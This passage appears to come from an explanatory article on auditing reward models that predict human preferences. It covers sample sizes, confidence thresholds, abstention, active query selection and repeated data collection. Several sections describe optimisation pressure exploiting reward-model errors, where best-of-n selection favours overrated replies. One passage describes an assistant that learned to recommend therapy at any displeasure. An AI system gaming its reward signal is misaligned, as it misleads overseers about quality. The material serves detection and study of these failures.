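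The repeats also show how accurate a model can be. If a person gives their usual answer with probability q, two of their answers match with probability q² + (1 − q)². If returning respondents match their old answers 76% of the time, q is about 86%, and a model that predicts 80% of their answers on similar pairs is close to that limit.

### How many people and how many pairs

Suppose 60% of the population prefers the chosen reply. The 95% margin of error on a share p, measured with n people, is

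1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

It takes about 93 respondents to bring the margin of error below ten percentage points, so that an observed 60% can be distinguished from a tie. But if the true share is 60%, the observed share will fall below that about half the time, so a vote of 93 people has only an even chance of confirming the majority. An 80% chance takes about twice as many people.

| True majority | Respondents for the margin to exclude a tie | Respondents for an 80% chance of confirming it |
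|---|---|---|
| 55% | 381 | 783 |
| 60% | 93 | 194 |
| 70% | 21 | 47 |

The number of pairs limits how low a reversal rate the developer can establish. If the model reversed the majority on 1% of pairs, a sample of 300 independent pairs would contain no reversals only about 5% of the time. If the developer finds none in 300, the rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs with no reversals, while a single reversal among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

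The check needs both many voters per pair and many pairs. With 93 voters and a true majority of 60%, the vote goes the wrong way about 2.4% of the time, so 300 such pairs would produce about seven apparent reversals even if the model predicted every majority correctly. The developer should count a reversal only when the vote is not close to a tie, and ask more people about the pairs where it is close. Collecting 93 votes on each of 300 pairs would cost about $5,600 if each answer took one minute and respondents earned $12 an hour, the rate Keswani and colleagues paid in their kidney study.

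Answers from the same person aren't independent, so a check needs more answers than it would if they were. If ten people each judge 30 pairs, and the correlation between the model's errors on one person's answers is 0.05, the 300 answers contain about as much information as 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.05), or 122, independent ones. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that accounting for raters' habits across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset about chatbot safety.

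Many audits use far fewer raters. *Forest vs Tree*, by Pandita, Korn and colleagues, studied how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. According to The Decoder, it concluded that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few to compare AI models reproducibly.

*CharacterFlywheel* reports an experiment at Meta in which three annotators judged each pair of replies from the company's social chat system. When the test used one randomly chosen answer per pair, training raised a reward model's accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same training raised it from 66.8% to 71.0%. This second test leaves out the pairs that divide people, so a developer still needs to check those separately. Training on single answers worked as well as training on unanimous ones, which suggests that extra votes are better used in the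 audit than in training.

### Looking behind the average

An average can hide serious errors. For example, suppose an audit of 300 pairs gave these results.

| Predicted support for the chosen reply | Pairs | Average actual support | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 54% | 30 |
| 60–80% | 120 | 68% | 12 |
| Over 80% | 80 | 66% | 16 |

The 30 reversals in the first row are mostly close calls, and getting those wrong does little harm. The 16 in the last row are more worrying because the model was confident about them. This kind of overconfidence is a known problem. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the predictions of Anthropic's reward models became less reliable at higher scores, and attributes this to a shortage of comparisons between good replies.

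The developer should also calculate agreement for each group of respondents. If a model predicts 84% of answers from nine tenths of the population and 44% from the remaining tenth, its average is 80%. A vote of 200 people would include only about 20 from the smaller group, so the agreement figure for that group would have a margin of error of about 22 points. It makes sense to recruit extra people from that group and give their answers less weight in the overall figure.

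An even split can come from different kinds of disagreement. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero et al., 2026) compares a population in which all six possible rankings of a, b and c are equally common with one in which half the people rank them a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Every pairwise vote is tied in both populations. But if the developer asks people to pick their favourite of the three, b gets a third of the votes in the first population and none in the second. Asking some respondents this kind of question would show whether an even split comes from two opposed camps.

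### What a random audit misses

Suppose a reward model greatly overrates a kind of reply that the language model writes once in 10,000 attempts. An audit of 300 random replies has a 3% chance of including one. But if the system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 replies, it will choose such a reply for nearly 10% of prompts, and an audit of 300 chosen replies should include about 29. If the developer then has the system pick from more than 1,000 replies, it will choose such replies more often, and the old audit will no longer describe the system.

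Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough average error rules out serious failures, but that no fixed level is low enough for every data distribution.

Even an audit of chosen replies will probably miss a failure that affects one prompt in 5,000. A developer can therefore add replies that seem more likely to be misjudged, such as those with extreme scores, those unlike anything in the comparisons, and those whose scores vary across an ensemble. The results then need to be weighted by how common each kind of reply is. Suppose 5% of chosen replies are unusual, and the audit includes 200 unusual and 200 ordinary ones. If the model reverses 30% of the unusual pairs and 2% of the ordinary ones, the overall rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%, while the unweighted rate in the audit is 16%.

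Meta's chat system shows one way to spot a possible problem without collecting new votes. Meta uses reward models to estimate how often each new version beats the last. For version 12, the estimated win rate was 70.7% on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. In a live test, a measure of how much people used the system fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign of over-optimisation. That threshold is based on only a few releases, and people can use a system heavily without approving of it, but a large gap between two estimates is a good reason to ask people.

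### Relying on a prediction or deferring

A developer doesn't have to trust every prediction equally. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, describe how a language model that judges pairs of replies can abstain when it isn't confident. Their method has three parts:

1. **Measure confidence.** The judge model sees a few example judgements and gives its own verdict. This is repeated with different sets of examples, which stand in for different annotators, and confidence is high when the verdicts agree.
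2. **Calibrate.** People judge about 500 pairs. Starting with the most confident verdicts, the developer lowers the confidence threshold for as long as a statistical upper limit on the rate of disagreement with people stays below the target.
3. **Defer.** If confidence is below the threshold, a stronger model tries. If no model is confident enough, the system abstains.

The upper limit allows for luck in the calibration sample. Suppose the target is 85% agreement, and 200 of the calibration pairs are above the threshold. A judge with a 15% error rate would make 30 errors on average. To keep the chance of wrongly passing such a judge below 10%, the developer can accept at most 23 errors.

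On real conversations with chatbots, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the full method judged 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever it gave that verdict a probability of at least 85% met the target in 0.1% of splits. People also disagreed more about the pairs on which the method abstained. On average, 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the others.

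The guarantee assumes that new pairs resemble the calibration pairs. The guarantee held when Jung and colleagues calibrated on replies from some language models and tested on replies from others, but those replies hadn't been selected for exploiting the judge. A developer who selects replies by score should calibrate on the selected replies. The guarantee is also an average over all accepted pairs, so it could hold while the judge fails badly on one topic.

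The right target depends on the stakes. Suppose a wrong choice does c times as much harm as falling back on an option that people have already approved. Relying on the prediction is worthwhile only if its chance of being wrong is below 1/c. If bad advice about wasps were 100 times as harmful as giving the familiar reply A, the developer would need 99% agreement, and would need about 300 calibration pairs without an error to establish it.

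Abstaining makes sense when the option is unfamiliar and a mistake would have serious consequences, or when people are divided. More comparisons are worth collecting when people have a clear preference but the model's prediction is uncertain or wrong. If 1,000 people split 51% to 49%, more answers about the same pair are unlikely to help, and the system might do better to offer both options.

### Choosing the questions

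When a developer does ask again, some comparisons are worth much more than others. In the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of features, the information that one answer provides about the weights is

p(1 − p) × ddᵀ

Here p is the predicted chance of one answer, d is the list of feature differences, and ddᵀ is the grid of their pairwise products. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and about 0.045 when the score gap is three points.

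A standard approach, called D-optimal design, adds up these grids and chooses questions that make the determinant of the total as large as possible. In the shed example, every recorded difference is a multiple of (1, 1), so the total has the form

s × [1, 1; 1, 1]

The determinant is zero no matter how many people compare replies A, B and C. If one person then compares reply D, which has four steps and no warnings, with reply B, which has two of each, the difference is (2, −2). If both answers are equally likely, the determinant rises to 4s, so a single answer about D adds the missing information.

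In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) apply this kind of calculation to the last layer of a neural reward model. They recommend choosing pairs that cover the range of features and have moderate score differences, and report better results than with other selection methods across several language models and datasets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, cautions that nobody has fully studied how well such approximations work for deep networks. It also describes methods for choosing which annotators to ask. These seem risky when the aim is to represent a population, because the most informative people may not be typical.

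Other recent results are less favourable to active selection. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on comparisons between the models' newly generated replies, using AI judges in place of people. Active selection gave no consistent improvement over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one small model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed when the pairs were random. But the selection method favoured pairs with the largest predicted score differences, which is nearly the opposite of what Shen and colleagues recommend, so the study provides little evidence about their approach.

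*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares several methods on simulated robot tasks. Active selection often helped when the labels were artificial and perfectly consistent, but when they came from many human annotators, none of the methods did better with it than with random questions. One possible reason is that active methods select close calls, where people's answers are least reliable.

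Active choice is probably most useful for filling obvious gaps, such as a feature that never varies. Questions chosen because the model was unsure about them can't be used to measure the model's overall accuracy, so the developer should keep a separate random sample for that.

### Collecting comparisons in rounds

The evidence for repeated rounds is stronger. In 2022, Anthropic updated its models about once a week. The researchers trained the best assistant they could, had people compare its replies, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and a new assistant on the result. Training tends to make an assistant's replies less varied, so they had people compare replies from several versions at once.

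To check that the benefit didn't come just from more data, they trained two assistants on equal amounts. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. The other used about 15,000 from each of three sources: the original dataset, replies selected by a reward model, and replies from the updated assistants. People clearly preferred the second assistant. Predicting which reply people would prefer also got harder as the replies improved. The final reward model was 74% accurate on the original comparisons, 70% on the selected replies and 67% on replies from the updated assistants.

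Meta's more recent figures show how quickly a reward model can go out of date. The table gives accuracy on three new batches of comparisons from late 2024, before and after Meta added each batch to the training data. Annotators read an existing conversation in "static" comparisons and chatted with the system in "interactive" ones.

| New batch | Static: before | Static: after | Interactive: before | Interactive: after |
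|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| 18 November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| 29 December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

Before each update, the reward model did little better than guessing on the interactive comparisons. The updates didn't reduce accuracy on older batches, which Meta attributes partly to keeping the annotators' instructions nearly constant. In a live test, training on prompts from conversations with the latest version, rather than earlier versions, raised the measure of use by 10.6%.

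Asking people again doesn't help if the question is bad. Anthropic's annotators tried to provoke harmful replies and then picked the *more* harmful of two, so the assistant learned what to avoid but not what a good answer to a difficult request looks like. Some versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they should ask people to choose the best reply instead.

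A sensible schedule depends on how fast the options change. A food charity with a fixed list of features might need only an occasional audit, while a chat system probably needs one after every major update. A sudden rise in scores, or in the share of predictions below the confidence threshold, is a reason to ask sooner.

### When asking shapes the answers

Repeated questions can change the preferences they are meant to measure. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats this as an advantage. In its system, a language model asks a person to comment on examples of an AI agent's behaviour, suggests considerations the person might be using, and offers additional ones. This continues until the person says their view is settled. The system then keeps asking about the remaining example with the highest uncertainty until uncertainty falls below a threshold.

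In two studies with 30 participants in total, adding the reflective dialogue improved accuracy by 9–12%. The dialogue may have helped people understand their own values better, as the reflective standard requires. People may also have adopted considerations that the language model suggested, which would make their judgments easier to predict without making the predictions more faithful to their original views.

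A developer can separate these effects to some extent by randomly assigning people to a reflective dialogue or to plain questions, then comparing how the two groups vote on the same new options. If the dialogue moves people in one direction, the developer should check whether different suggestions would have moved them elsewhere. Respondents in any audit should vote before they see the model's prediction, and each audit should include some new respondents.

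### When respondents change their minds

Suppose the model predicts that most people will like reply D, but 55% of 200 respondents reject it. A month later, the same people vote again, and 55% now prefer it. The developer's response should depend on how the votes changed. If 30 people switched to D and 10 switched away, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided only about 0.2% of the time. If those 40 people had instead split 22 to 18 in favor of D, the difference would look like ordinary wavering.

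The developer still needs to find out why a real shift happened. If fresh respondents' answers show it too, perhaps because of news about wasp stings, the developer has good reason to give the newer answers more weight. If only the returning respondents' answers have changed, taking part may have changed their views. People who use the system might also have grown used to replies like D because it kept producing them, so it helps to include some people who have never used it.

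Keswani and colleagues argue that developers need to ask people for their reasons, because choices alone are often not enough to tell reflection from tiredness. They suggest either presenting more cases to someone who keeps changing their mind or showing that person where their answers conflict.

In the meantime, it is usually safer for the developer to follow the rejection and use a familiar reply, especially if the decision would be hard to undo. The later vote can change what the system does from that point on, but the original prediction should still count as an error about what people wanted at the time.

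The developer should also ask again about predictions that respondents accepted. Suppose a model and the respondents both choose at random, so they agree on 50 of 100 pairs. If the developer repeats only the 50 rejected pairs, about 25 of the answers will change to match the model's predictions, and the model will appear to be right 75% of the time.
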